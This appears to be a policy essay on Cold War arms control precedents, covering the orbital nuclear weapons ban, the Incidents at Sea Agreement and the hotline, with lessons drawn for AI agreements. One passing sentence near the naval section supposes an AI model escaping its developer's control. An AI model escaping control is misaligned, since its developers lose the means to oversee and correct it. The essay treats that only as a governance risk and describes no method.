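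If this account is right, the Soviets had hesitated partly over a demand that Kennedy had dropped a year earlier. But Garthoff was not the only one working on the problem, as Mexico had proposed a draft treaty in June. The test ban had also improved relations over the summer. In 1965 another Soviet diplomat, G. S. Stashevski, claimed some of the credit for a different private talk in 1963, according to a cable from New York (State Department, 1965). He was asking the Americans for reassurance about a planned military space station at the time, so he had a reason to remind them of past favours.

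Spy satellites probably mattered more than any single conversation. The Soviets had long denounced them as a violation of sovereignty, and the CIA worried that Moscow would try to ban them along with orbital bombs. By the summer of 1963, the Soviet Union had useful spy satellites of its own and had stopped objecting. Buono calls this tacit acceptance "the biggest prize of all" for Washington. A ban on bombs in orbit helped American officials argue that satellites used only for observation were peaceful, even when the military ran them. So the United States gained something it valued by giving up weapons it had no plans to build.

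### From a resolution to Article IV

Kennedy did not want a formal agreement because he hoped to avoid trouble in Congress. His advisers settled on a General Assembly resolution, which would not be legally binding. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records Secretary of State Dean Rusk saying that they were starting at the "bottom of the ladder" of obligations and would see how far up they went.

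At the same meeting, the Joint Chiefs' representative wanted the text to mention "weapons of mass destruction" but not "nuclear weapons". The Chiefs had hoped to keep the right to put small nuclear weapons in orbit, which others at the meeting understood to be for shooting down missiles. Rusk said the United States should stay out of the arrangement unless it would answer yes if asked whether "weapons of mass destruction" covered all nuclear weapons.

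Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had a more practical objection to allowing large numbers of nuclear-armed defence satellites. Nobody would be inspecting satellites, so the main safeguard was that there were few objects in orbit, and allowing so many would remove it. He said there would be reason to worry if 100 to 500 objects appeared.

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884, *Question of general and complete disarmament*, without a vote on 17 October 1963. The resolution welcomes US and Soviet statements that they did not intend to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space, and calls on all states to refrain from doing so.

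The United States pressed for a treaty in 1965 and 1966. Its draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space, and FAS reports that the United States accepted the wider scope. The first paragraph of Article IV repeats the resolution's wording almost exactly but makes it binding. The parties promise "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction, and not to "station such weapons in outer space in any other manner".

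The article's ban leaves a good deal out. The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, though lawyers traditionally take the term to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The article also lets missiles cross space and allows states to keep anti-satellite weapons on the ground. In *Space Arms Control*, Su (2015) considers its largest loophole to be the lack of any ban on conventional weapons in orbit. Some scholars think the negotiators did not foresee such weapons, while others think the United States left them out on purpose. Su finds the first explanation doubtful because by 1960 the Pentagon had approved a programme for a spacecraft that would approach Soviet satellites and destroy them.

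The article also has no provision for checking compliance. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit*, which draws on Johnson administration files, reports that American negotiators had orders to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement. The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty but warned in 1966 that the United States could not tell whether an object in orbit carried a bomb. Other officials thought this mattered little because they reasoned that one weapon in orbit would not upset the strategic balance, and that a useful force would need many weapons and a large supporting effort that would be hard to hide. According to a memo to the secretary of defense, another country could still orbit a small number undetected.

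### A poor way to deliver a bomb

The argument that the ban was easy rests on a long series of American studies. In 1955 the National Security Council concluded that using satellites to attack targets on Earth would "always be a poor choice". Eisenhower's science advisers said much the same in 1958, and the deputy secretary of defense told the Air Force to leave orbital bombing out of its plans. In 1962 the intelligence agencies judged that, until the end of the decade, orbital weapons would be worse than ordinary missiles in accuracy, reaction time, choice of targets and vulnerability to attack. Rusk later told the Senate that they would cost more and be hard to keep ready, and that they might accidentally fall on the country that launched them.

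In September 1962, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said publicly that either side could station nuclear weapons in orbit, but that doing so was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* similarly describes the treaty as closing off "unattractive avenues for military competition".

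Still, orbital weapons had some support. Generals including Curtis LeMay asked for research on them in 1958, and the Air Force later commissioned several secret studies. The economist Thomas Schelling, a leading thinker on arms control, argued that bombs in orbit might strengthen deterrence by making a surprise attack riskier. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs thought that orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles on land and in submarines. They worried that under a ban the Soviets could secretly develop a system while the United States did not. The treaty may even have restrained the United States in one case. When a newspaper reported in June 1967 that the Pentagon planned nuclear-armed satellites to destroy missiles, State Department officials concluded internally that such a system would violate the treaty.

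Supporters of early bans can accept most of the critics' evidence. Lamberth and Scharre think bans come more easily before armed forces rely on a weapon, and no units, factories or budgets depended on orbital bombs. That could have changed if governments had waited, even if the weapons remained poor. Gilpatric said there would be "no greater stimulus" to a Soviet programme than an American one, and the US arms control agency warned of a "grim game" in which each side built new systems to counter the other's. On this view, the ban was worth having because it removed a reason to start. This is hard to prove because we cannot observe whether a race would have begun without the ban. A better test is what happened when a government later found a use for nuclear weapons in space.

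### The Soviet missile that stopped short of an orbit

The treaty had been in force for less than a month when McNamara announced, on 3 November 1967, that the Soviet Union was probably testing a "fractional orbital bombardment system", or FOBS (McNamara, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967).

An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls in an arc. A FOBS missile puts its warhead into a low orbit, about 100 miles up. Before the warhead completes an orbit, a rocket slows it and it drops toward its target, then roughly 500 miles and three minutes away. Because the warhead flew so low, it could escape detection by some warning radars. It could also come from the south, which the main warning radars did not cover. Its flight could also be up to ten minutes shorter.

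McNamara thought the Soviets wanted the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System for use against American bombers, which needed warning time to take off. To gain surprise, the Soviets would have to accept a much smaller warhead, of one to three megatons, and poor accuracy. The United States had considered such a missile years before and decided against it. It was also deploying new over-the-horizon radars that would restore about 15 minutes' warning.

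He then said the system did not violate the treaty, because it used "a fractional orbit, not a full orbit". Edward Welsh, who ran the White House's space council, objected the next day that Article IV does not mention full orbits. He wrote that a spacecraft is in orbit once it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if someone brings it down before it does. He thought the tests were lawful only if they carried no warhead.

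Spurgeon Keeny, then on the White House staff, agreed that the absence of a warhead was the main point. But he thought the article was meant to cover weapons kept in orbit during peacetime as a threat, and that FOBS should be classed with ordinary missiles, which would carry warheads into space only in a war. He also warned against relying too heavily on the distinction between partial and multiple orbits. The Soviet system was clearly capable of both, and nobody had worked out what the US government would say if the system completed two orbits with no sign of a warhead on board.

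The government nevertheless kept McNamara's distinction and extended it. In a cable to all American diplomatic posts, filed with his transcript, the State Department said that even a test with a live warhead would be lawful because the warhead would not complete an orbit. Under Welsh's definition, such a test would clearly have been a violation.

Washington had reasons to be lenient. *Bombs in orbit* attributes Washington's reading of the ban mainly to the need for Soviet help in finishing the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A second essay, The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition*, is more favorable to the officials and argues that they kept to what the negotiators had meant. It also points out that the same reading protected American weapons. The United States had nuclear-armed rockets on the ground for destroying satellites and was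 planning others to intercept missiles, all of which would explode in space without being stationed there.

The Soviet Union deployed 18 FOBS launchers from 1968 and dismantled them in 1982 and 1983. According to Buono, it never put a warhead in orbit. This case mostly supports the critics. Moscow had begun work on such missiles in 1961 and 1962, before the ban, and continued after it. It gave up only the option of leaving the warheads in orbit, which McNamara said would just have given the Americans more warning and a chance to shoot them down. The precedent also outlasted the launchers. When Vladimir Putin presented a missile in 2018 that could apparently take the same southern route, the State Department accused Russia of breaking a different treaty but did not mention Article IV.

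### A weapon against satellites

The other possible use for a nuclear weapon in orbit is to destroy satellites. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. Electrons from the explosion became trapped in the Earth's magnetic field, where satellites flew through them repeatedly. There were 24 satellites in orbit at the time, and Porteous reports that the test damaged or destroyed eight.

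Today about 90 percent of satellites are in low orbits, and most of those belong to companies that have saved money by using parts with less protection against radiation. A study by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency found that one small nuclear explosion at high altitude could disable all the unprotected satellites in these orbits within weeks or months. Such an attack might appeal to a country that has few satellites and faces an enemy that depends on thousands.

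In 2024 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said publicly that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon in violation of the treaty. Putin denied it. Article IV gives other countries no procedure for finding out who is right. Sullivan's charge is also hard to reconcile with what the US government told its embassies in 1967, that the treaty did not prohibit developing or even testing systems that could carry nuclear weapons. On that reading, Russia would break the treaty only by putting a weapon in orbit.

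In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban and urge states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit, which would have gone beyond Article IV. Thirteen of the 15 members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the draft. Russia said the Council should call for keeping all weapons out of space, and its own draft to that effect failed in May with seven votes in favour. Moscow also refused a separate ban in 1962 by tying it to something larger. This time it could point to a real gap in the treaty, which does not ban conventional weapons in orbit.

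The Russian case is the best argument for early bans. In 1963 most people worried about bombs falling from orbit on cities, but the negotiators banned all nuclear weapons in orbit, whatever their target, so the ban also covers a weapon meant to destroy satellites. A government that saw a use for such a weapon would have had more reason to refuse the ban in 2024 than anyone had in 1963. It is unclear whether the ban will restrain such a government. The United States has accused Russia of developing the weapon but not of putting it in orbit, and outsiders cannot tell whether the treaty is part of the reason.

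The new danger also undermines the reasoning that made officials comfortable without inspections in 1966. They could tolerate a few hidden bombs because so few would not change the balance, but a single anti-satellite weapon could do enormous damage. Wiesner's safeguard is gone too, now that trackers follow more than 48,600 objects in space.

An AI agreement would face this problem from the start if one secret project could cause a catastrophe, because detecting only large-scale cheating would not be enough. Governments might still act early, as they did in 1963, on uses of AI that no military yet wants, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control was a promise of that sort, easy to make and possibly valuable later. It is too late to ban more capable AI models in general before anyone wants them, because the leading companies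 are already competing to build them.

### How to look inside a satellite

In the 1960s the US military planned a spacecraft that could fly close to a suspicious satellite, and considered fitting it with detectors for nuclear material. The programme lost its funding before any test flight. Porteous argues that the technical obstacles to such inspections have since disappeared and only political ones remain. She proposes agreed rules for approaching another country's satellite safely, standards for the sensors, and advance notice of any spacecraft that carries nuclear material, because some lawful spacecraft use reactors or radioactive batteries that could set off a false alarm.

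The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) and two American organisations held a meeting on the subject in May 2026. GCSP's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) gives a more cautious account of the technology. Radars and telescopes can follow an object in orbit but cannot show what is inside it. For that, an inspector would need to get close, and the participants discussed several kinds of sensor:

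- A gamma-ray spectrometer measures the energies of the gamma rays that nuclear material gives off. It needs only one inspecting satellite and no help from the owner, so several experts thought it could work on an unwilling target.
- X-ray equipment would use two satellites, with the suspect satellite between them. All three would have to stay in line, so the owner would have to cooperate.
- Neutron detectors would look for another kind of radiation from a warhead.

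Distance is the main difficulty. Radiation spreads out as it travels, so a detector twice as far away receives a quarter as much. It needs four times as long to detect the warhead, or 16 times as long if background radiation is much stronger than the signal. Shielding around the warhead would make detection even harder. Porteous writes that modern sensors can detect nuclear material from "significant distances" but gives no figures. The proposal depends heavily on those figures, because an inspector that can work from far away is much less likely to alarm the satellite's owner than one that has to fly alongside.

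The law may be less of an obstacle to inspection. In 1967 American officials argued that the treaty allowed a state to inspect a foreign satellite up close, as long as the inspector did not interfere with peaceful activities. But an inspection without permission could still look like the start of an attack, and NASA warned at the time that the satellite might be booby-trapped. The Geneva participants also discussed inspections before launch, which would avoid the need to reach satellites in orbit but require a state to let foreigners near its rockets.

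Most participants thought that reopening the treaty was unrealistic, and few expected governments to negotiate a formal inspection protocol soon. They preferred to start with fuller registration of satellites and shared tracking data from governments and companies. They noted that governments had already agreed to some such measures but had not carried them out. Some also doubted the value of an inspection led by the United States, because the accused country would call it rigged. They suggested giving the observations, or the equipment itself, to neutral countries that could reach their own conclusions.

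## Why the Incidents at Sea Agreement lasted

American and Soviet sailors could tell without special sensors whether the other side was keeping the Incidents at Sea Agreement, because any violator came too close to their own ships. The two navies kept meeting to discuss such cases after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and shot down a Korean airliner, even though their governments had cut off all other direct military contact. The United States has since tried similar arrangements with China, with much worse results. Comparing the two cases helps show which of the usual explanations for the accord's success hold up.

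### From collisions to a signature

Until about 1960 most of the dangerous encounters were in the air. American planes gathered intelligence along the Soviet border and sometimes inside it, and the United States lost more than 200 airmen, by the account in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012). Then the Soviet navy began to sail far from home. Its ships got in the way of American carriers that were launching aircraft or refuelling, aimed weapons at them and blinded their crews with searchlights.

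The US and Soviet navies harassed each other's ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US Navy, called this an "extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken" and admitted that the Americans played it too. Winkler quotes him in a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who headed the Soviet navy, complained that American warplanes flew low over Soviet ships and shadowed cargo vessels to intimidate them.

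In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet destroyers on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted the government to consider letting the navy open fire in such cases. President Lyndon Johnson proposed talks instead. The Federation of American Scientists dates his offer to March 1968, while Winkler dates it to 16 April. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber that had made several close passes over the carrier *Essex* crashed into the sea, killing its crew, but the Soviet government still did not take up the offer.

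The Soviet Union accepted the American proposal for talks on 10 November 1970, and nobody is sure why. A British carrier had collided with a Soviet destroyer the evening before, but Winkler doubts that a bureaucracy could react so quickly. The American diplomat who received the answer suspected it was a goodwill gesture, since Moscow was about to release two American generals whose plane had landed in Soviet Armenia by mistake. A Soviet captain gave another reason at a reception in Leningrad the next year. He said his navy had grown so quickly that men in their early thirties commanded its new missile ships, and their superiors worried that these men lacked the maturity and skill to handle the ships near the Americans.

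The first round of talks took place in Moscow in October 1971. John Warner, then under secretary of the navy, came home with a provisional text that met the main American aims. *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (Sonnenfeldt, 1971) and its attached papers show that this was partly because the Soviets had agreed to put off the question of aircraft flying close to other aircraft, which Warner had no authority to discuss. They would expect some concession on it later. In *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, Kissinger (1971) gave the government less than a month to study that question and suggest what form an agreement might take.

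Nixon's trip to Moscow set a deadline for the talks. When he announced it, Warner's deputy Herbert Okun concluded that a deal was certain because "leaders want to sign agreements at summits". The second round took place in Washington in May 1972. Each round lasted nine days. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith attributes the speed to naval staffs who discussed practical matters away from political attention. Warner and Gorshkov signed the agreement on 25 May.

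### What a captain had to do

The accord permitted surveillance, so the captain of a Soviet destroyer could follow an American carrier in the Mediterranean. But he had to stay well clear of the carrier and its formation, and give it room when it launched aircraft or refueled. The ban on mock attacks kept him from pointing his weapons at the carrier, and he could not fire anything in its direction. He signaled his intentions with international signals, and later with special signals that the two navies worked out in the accord's first year.

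The agreement placed matching duties on the Americans. Their ships could not manoeuvre in formation through internationally recognised traffic lanes, and had to show a warning signal when they exercised with submerged submarines. Their pilots could not perform aerobatics over Soviet ships or drop anything dangerous near them. Both navies had to announce dangerous activities a few days ahead.

A captain who thought the other side had broken the rules reported it to his own navy. His navy could then complain to the other side's attaché and raise the case again at the yearly review, which alternated between Washington and Moscow.

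At the first review, in May 1973, the two sides added a protocol promising not to make mock attacks on each other's non-military ships. This particularly interested the Soviet Union because its merchant fleet had grown from two million deadweight tons at the end of the Second World War to more than 13 million, and its navy could not protect so many ships around the world.

American naval intelligence opposed the fixed distances that the Soviets wanted, because it needed to get close to Soviet ships. Soviet officers could look over American warships that were open to the public during hundreds of foreign port visits, but Soviet ships were much less accessible. American officials also feared setting a precedent for the law of the sea talks then under way, where other countries might use such a rule to keep foreign navies away from their coasts. Some members of the American delegations later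 told Winkler that the Soviet idea was probably benign.

"Well clear" has no set distance, so it is a matter of judgement. That can be dangerous, because an American captain must defend his ship against demonstrated hostile intent and may have only seconds to decide whether a low-flying jet has shown any. Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, thinks it may be time for fixed distances, since ships no longer need to be close to watch each other and can easily measure how far apart they are. Russian officials were still asking for fixed distances in 2016, and in 2017 a deputy foreign minister said the accord could be refreshed.

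The negotiators also left out encounters between submerged submarines. According to Smith, the Americans insisted on this. The likely reason is that a submarine depends on hiding, and it could not signal its intentions or complain about a near miss without revealing where it had been.

These omissions suited the stronger navy, which kept its freedom to go almost anywhere. From 1986, Moscow tried to change that by proposing limits on naval exercises, zones closed to warships and areas free of nuclear weapons. Lacy (1991), in *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building*, reports that Washington refused nearly all of these proposals, and points out that geographic limits at sea help the weaker side. The accord had by then produced more than a decade of useful meetings, so the refusal is some evidence against supporters' hope that small agreements reliably lead to larger ones.

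### Fewer incidents, with some bad years

The only figures for the accord's effect are third-hand. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, cites a retired American admiral's claim that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, but does not explain what counted as an incident. The number had also dropped sharply from late 1968 through 1969, before the agreement existed, and risen again in 1970, so a two-year fall is weak evidence on its own that the accord reduced incidents.

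Later testimony is more persuasive because it covers a longer period. In October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. In an April 1981 memo, held in the Reagan Library's *Navy* folder, the State Department credited the accord with having "dramatically reduced" dangerous incidents. Navy Secretary John Lehman, who was building up the American fleet to fight the Soviet one, had little reason to flatter Moscow. He said in 1983 the accord had "worked very well", and in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

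Lehman also gave evidence that each side changed its behaviour. When a form of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Soviets disliked the way American fighters joined up with bombers that flew towards American exercises, and the US Navy changed its procedures. These concessions were small, but each navy gave up something it had been doing, and there is no similar evidence for the ban on orbital weapons.

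The accord came under strain in April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan. The United States had sent the landing ship *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. It complained that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the rules six times between 11 and 18 April, and two more incidents followed that month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review planned for Moscow in May. Winkler describes how M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued against postponement because the Soviets might claim that the United States had breached the accord and that the accord needed renegotiating. Cifrino also argued that the review was the proper place to seek redress for violations.

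The Americans went to Moscow but cut the visit from ten days to five and refused the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital, which annoyed their hosts. The reviews remained just as plain under Ronald Reagan. In 1981 the Soviet delegation visited the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia, whereas earlier delegations had toured New York and Newport.

The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 and the Soviet navy interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016), the United States protested through the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, summed up the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said the Soviets stopped. At the 1984 review,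 an American admiral found the Soviets open about what had happened and eager to save the agreement. This account comes from American officers, and the Soviets may have had other reasons to stop, but it describes an angry complaint that got results.

In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed the agreement's May review until November because a Soviet soldier had killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany. In February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* off Crimea. The American ships had entered waters claimed by the Soviet Union to assert the right of innocent passage, which lets ships cross another state's coastal waters if they do no harm. The Soviet Union held that foreign warships needed permission.

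The accord applies on and over the high seas, so it did not really cover this dispute. The two governments settled it in September 1989 with a joint statement that warships need neither permission nor prior notice for innocent passage through territorial waters. The Soviet Union had accepted the American view of the law, which also suited its navy, since by then it wanted to sail past other countries' coasts.

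Relations with Russia have tested the accord again since 2014. In April 2016, Russian attack jets repeatedly flew over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, at one point about 30 feet away. Two months later, the two navies met in Naples and reaffirmed the agreement, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016). But Russian jets flew close over another destroyer in February 2017, and that November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea. Moss mentions gaps of several years between reviews, and the U.S. Navy held none in 2020 because of the pandemic.

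The accord has apparently stayed in force since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but without any publicly known review. Winkler wrote in late 2023, in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, that it "remains in place with Russia today". An agreement can remain in force for years after the parties stop putting effort into it, so its legal survival is weak evidence of how well Russian pilots now follow the rules.

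### Which explanations hold up

Better relations explain why the agreement was signed, but not why it lasted. Redden and Saunders count détente, the easing of tension in the early 1970s, among three main causes of the 1972 agreement. Détente was over by 1980, but reviews under the agreement continued.

The other two causes better explain why the agreement lasted. One is that each side had come to depend on ships and aircraft that the other could easily harass. In the 1950s the United States did most of the spying, from bases around the Soviet Union, and Moscow had little to lose by attacking American planes. By 1970 Soviet intelligence ships and long-range aircraft were working off both American coasts and following American fleets everywhere, so rules that protected American spying now protected Soviet spying too.

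The accord came under most strain in waters near the Soviet Union, which fits this explanation. The *Harlan County* was in the Barents Sea, the search for the Korean airliner was off the Soviet island of Sakhalin, and the bumping happened in the Black Sea. The Soviet Union had more to protect there than in the middle of an ocean, and no Soviet ship was doing quite the same thing off the American coast. A few well-known cases cannot prove the point, but they suggest that restraint was weakest where the two sides were least equally exposed.

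The remaining cause is fear that an incident might escalate. Redden and Saunders think this probably mattered most, though they admit the evidence does not allow a precise ranking. Pilots in the 1950s had flown in small numbers under constant orders from the ground, which gave governments time to think. But a collision between warships could draw in others nearby before anyone in Washington or Moscow understood what had happened. The Soviet exercise of 1970, with more than 200 vessels, showed how crowded the sea could become. Both countries also had large nuclear arsenals by then.

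The accord was easier to run because each navy could see what the other did at sea and did not have to wait for it to report its own incidents. Visibility alone had not stopped the harassment of the 1960s, but it gave complaints solid evidence once both navies wanted to hear them. By contrast, a foreign government would rarely be present when an AI model escaped its developer's control, so the AI incident channel depends on each government reporting its own accidents.

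The navies also kept their disputes private. American officers marked papers for the reviews "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". Peter Schoette, a diplomat who attended two reviews in the 1980s, recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the rules and promising to punish him. Schoette thought this was unheard of in arms control, and the admiral probably would not have said it to reporters. But privacy cannot be the whole explanation, because the American and Chinese militaries agreed in 1998 to keep their own maritime consultations confidential and got much less from them.

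Camaraderie among sailors helped the meetings. Before the first review, Vice Admiral John Weinel told the American delegation not to brag, to show no interest in secrets and to be completely honest. The next morning his Soviet counterpart, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, demanded to know where his luggage was. The airline had lost it, but Weinel replied that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was.

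The Soviet navy also valued the relationship for the status it conferred. It ranked low among the Soviet armed services, and it was the only one with a direct link to its American counterpart. Dennis Blair, who had attended a review, told a White House colleague in 1981 that the Soviets valued the talks more than the Americans did, as "a membership badge in the superpower navy club". In 1980 their delegates kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet navy that had invaded Afghanistan. This pride explains much of their conduct in 1984, because it gave the navy its own stake in keeping the accord, whatever the Politburo thought of the United States that year.

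Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, concludes that this navy-to-navy channel changed the behaviour of the two fleets more than ordinary diplomacy did. That seems right, but the diplomats had the harder job because they made most of their attempts when only one side was exposed.

### The same rules with China

The text of the accord is easy to copy. By 1996 Russia had similar agreements with 11 other countries, including Britain, France and Japan. Arab states and Israel agreed on a version for the Middle East in December 1994.

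The United States and China signed their first arrangement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, in January 1998. The Americans kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it recalled the Cold War. The agreement provides for yearly talks but lacks detailed rules for ships. Redden and Saunders found that the Americans wanted to use the meetings to work out safety procedures, while the Chinese wanted to discuss wider political and military issues.

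The 1998 agreement between the United States and China did not prevent a collision in April 2001 between a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 spy plane about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost, and China held the American crew for 11 days. The two sides did not hold a special meeting under the agreement until September. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship. Two of them, both cargo ships, tried to snag its sonar cable and then stopped in front of the *Impeccable*.

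More detailed rules followed in 2014. In April, 21 Pacific navies meeting in Qingdao, China, reconfirmed their commitment to the signals in the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which naval officers from the region had drafted in 2000. The code is voluntary, and an earlier version left disputes to the governments concerned. In November, the American and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum with rules for encounters between ships. It borrowed its ban on mock attacks from the 1972 accord. The two countries added rules for aircraft ten months later.

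On paper, the United States and China have most of the arrangements that Washington and Moscow had. But Winkler found in 2023 that periods of confrontation continued. He quoted Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the Pacific, who believed that Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive. Winkler suggests an agreement between the two governments instead of their defence ministries, because Beijing has repeatedly ordered its defence ministry to break off contacts, usually over Taiwan.

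The underlying dispute is over China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The law of the sea gives a coastal state control over fishing, minerals and other resources in its zone. The United States holds that foreign armed forces may still sail, fly and spy there. China regards American surveillance in the zone as hostile and illegal.

Redden and Saunders argue that China harasses American ships and planes to discourage surveillance by making it riskier. They compare this to Thomas Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". Chinese leaders seem to think that a collision would stay limited and that Americans are more afraid of one. Good professional relations have not changed this. The two navies worked together smoothly against pirates in the Gulf of Aden while their encounters near China remained tense.

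The same rules would require China to give up more than the Soviet Union did. In 1972 the Soviet Union gave up a kind of harassment that it had also begun to suffer. China would be giving up a tool against surveillance that it badly wants to end, and it had far less surveillance of its own near the United States for the rules to protect. An agreement can therefore require much more change from one pair of rivals than from another, even if the wording is almost the same. Proposals for rules on American and Chinese drones would face the same difficulty near the Chinese coast.

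Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who worked on the 1998 agreement, thinks an American-Chinese version of the 1972 accord would be a mistake. His best argument is that China would demand fixed distances, as the Soviets did, and Washington probably wouldn't refuse them again. China could then use the distances to push American ships and planes out of the zone.

He also points out that an agreement between navies would not bind the coastguard-type agencies, fishing boats and cargo ships that had done most of the recent harassing when he wrote. The 1973 protocol with the Soviet Union does not solve this problem, because it protected civilian ships from mock attacks but did not bar them from harassing others. A new agreement could in principle cover such vessels, but Washington would have to show that Beijing was directing them.

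Some of his other reasons are weaker. He feared that an accord would flatter the Chinese navy by treating it as an equal when it had no aircraft carriers in service and the Americans had 11. China has since put three into service. He also argues that existing rules of navigation are enough, though he lists many occasions when China ignored them. Redden and Saunders agree that the rules are adequate, but they attribute the problem to China's reasons for breaking them, which another set of rules would not remove.

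Those reasons could change. Pedrozo notes that as China's navy travels further, China may change its view of military activity off foreign coasts, as the Soviet Union did in 1989. Redden and Saunders thought in 2012 that some of the conditions behind the 1972 accord might develop over the next 10 to 15 years. In late 2023 Winkler wrote of a reported increase in encounters.

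## Does a crisis line help if one side does not answer?

A written message can help even if nobody replies. The line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 printed each message at the other end, and both governments had promised to deliver it promptly to their leader. The two main lines between Washington and Beijing are telephone links, so someone has to answer, and in several crises nobody did.

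### A teletype, not a telephone

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev mostly wrote to each other through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes Kennedy's advisers trying to guess Moscow's intentions from Khrushchev's contradictory letters. At the end of the crisis, Khrushchev had his answer read out on Radio Moscow to save time.

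Both governments had already proposed better communication between leaders, but only as part of their plans for general disarmament. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the Soviet proposal could not be separated from the rest of Moscow's plan. In December 1962 the United States proposed a direct link that the two countries could adopt by itself, and Moscow accepted the following April. This supports the case for narrow accords better than the test ban does, since the Soviet Union accepted the narrower offer within four months. But the missile crisis had just frightened both governments, and that may have mattered more than separating the link from general disarmament.

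The main circuit was a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The backup was a radio circuit through Tangier. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding*, the Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian. The United States sold Moscow the encoding machines. Each government prepared the tapes for decoding the messages it sent and delivered them through the other side's embassy in its capital. The tapes for Moscow, for example, went through the Soviet embassy in Washington. The two leaders were to use the line in a "time of emergency", which the memorandum does not define.

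The line opened on 30 August 1963. It carried only New Year's greetings until June 1967, according to *Hot Line*, a page on the website The Liberty Incident, which is about an attack on an American ship that month.

An agreement of September 1971 added two satellite circuits, one through Intelsat and one through the Soviet Union's Molniya satellites. They did not start working until January 1978, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. The two countries then kept the cable as a backup and dropped the radio.

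A second agreement, in July 1984, added fax machines. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1984), Ronald Reagan said that maps and pictures could help resolve some kinds of misunderstanding. According to a government text in the Aerospace Corporation's collection, talks on the fax link opened in Moscow in August 1983 and resumed in January 1984. A Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner between those two rounds, but the talks, like the naval accord, continued through the tense winter that followed. The fax machines were working by 1986, and a computer link with email followed in 2008.

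None of this made the line fit for a nuclear war. Miller cites a Harvard group that doubted in 1983 that the line would survive more than a very limited nuclear exchange. The defence scholar Desmond Ball reached a similar conclusion in 1991.

### Twenty messages in six days

The first serious message came from Moscow on 5 June 1967, the day war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, urged President Lyndon Johnson to use his influence on Israel. The two men had exchanged 20 messages by the time the fighting stopped on 10 June, according to an editorial note by the Office of the Historian.

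The start was clumsy. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had the line extended to the White House when he discovered this. The Soviets kept asking whether Johnson was at the machine and did not want to begin until he was. American operators then asked their Moscow colleagues how to address Kosygin, and Johnson's first message went out to "Comrade Kosygin". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, tells the story in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. A Soviet diplomat at the other end told him the Russians had wondered if Johnson was making fun of them.

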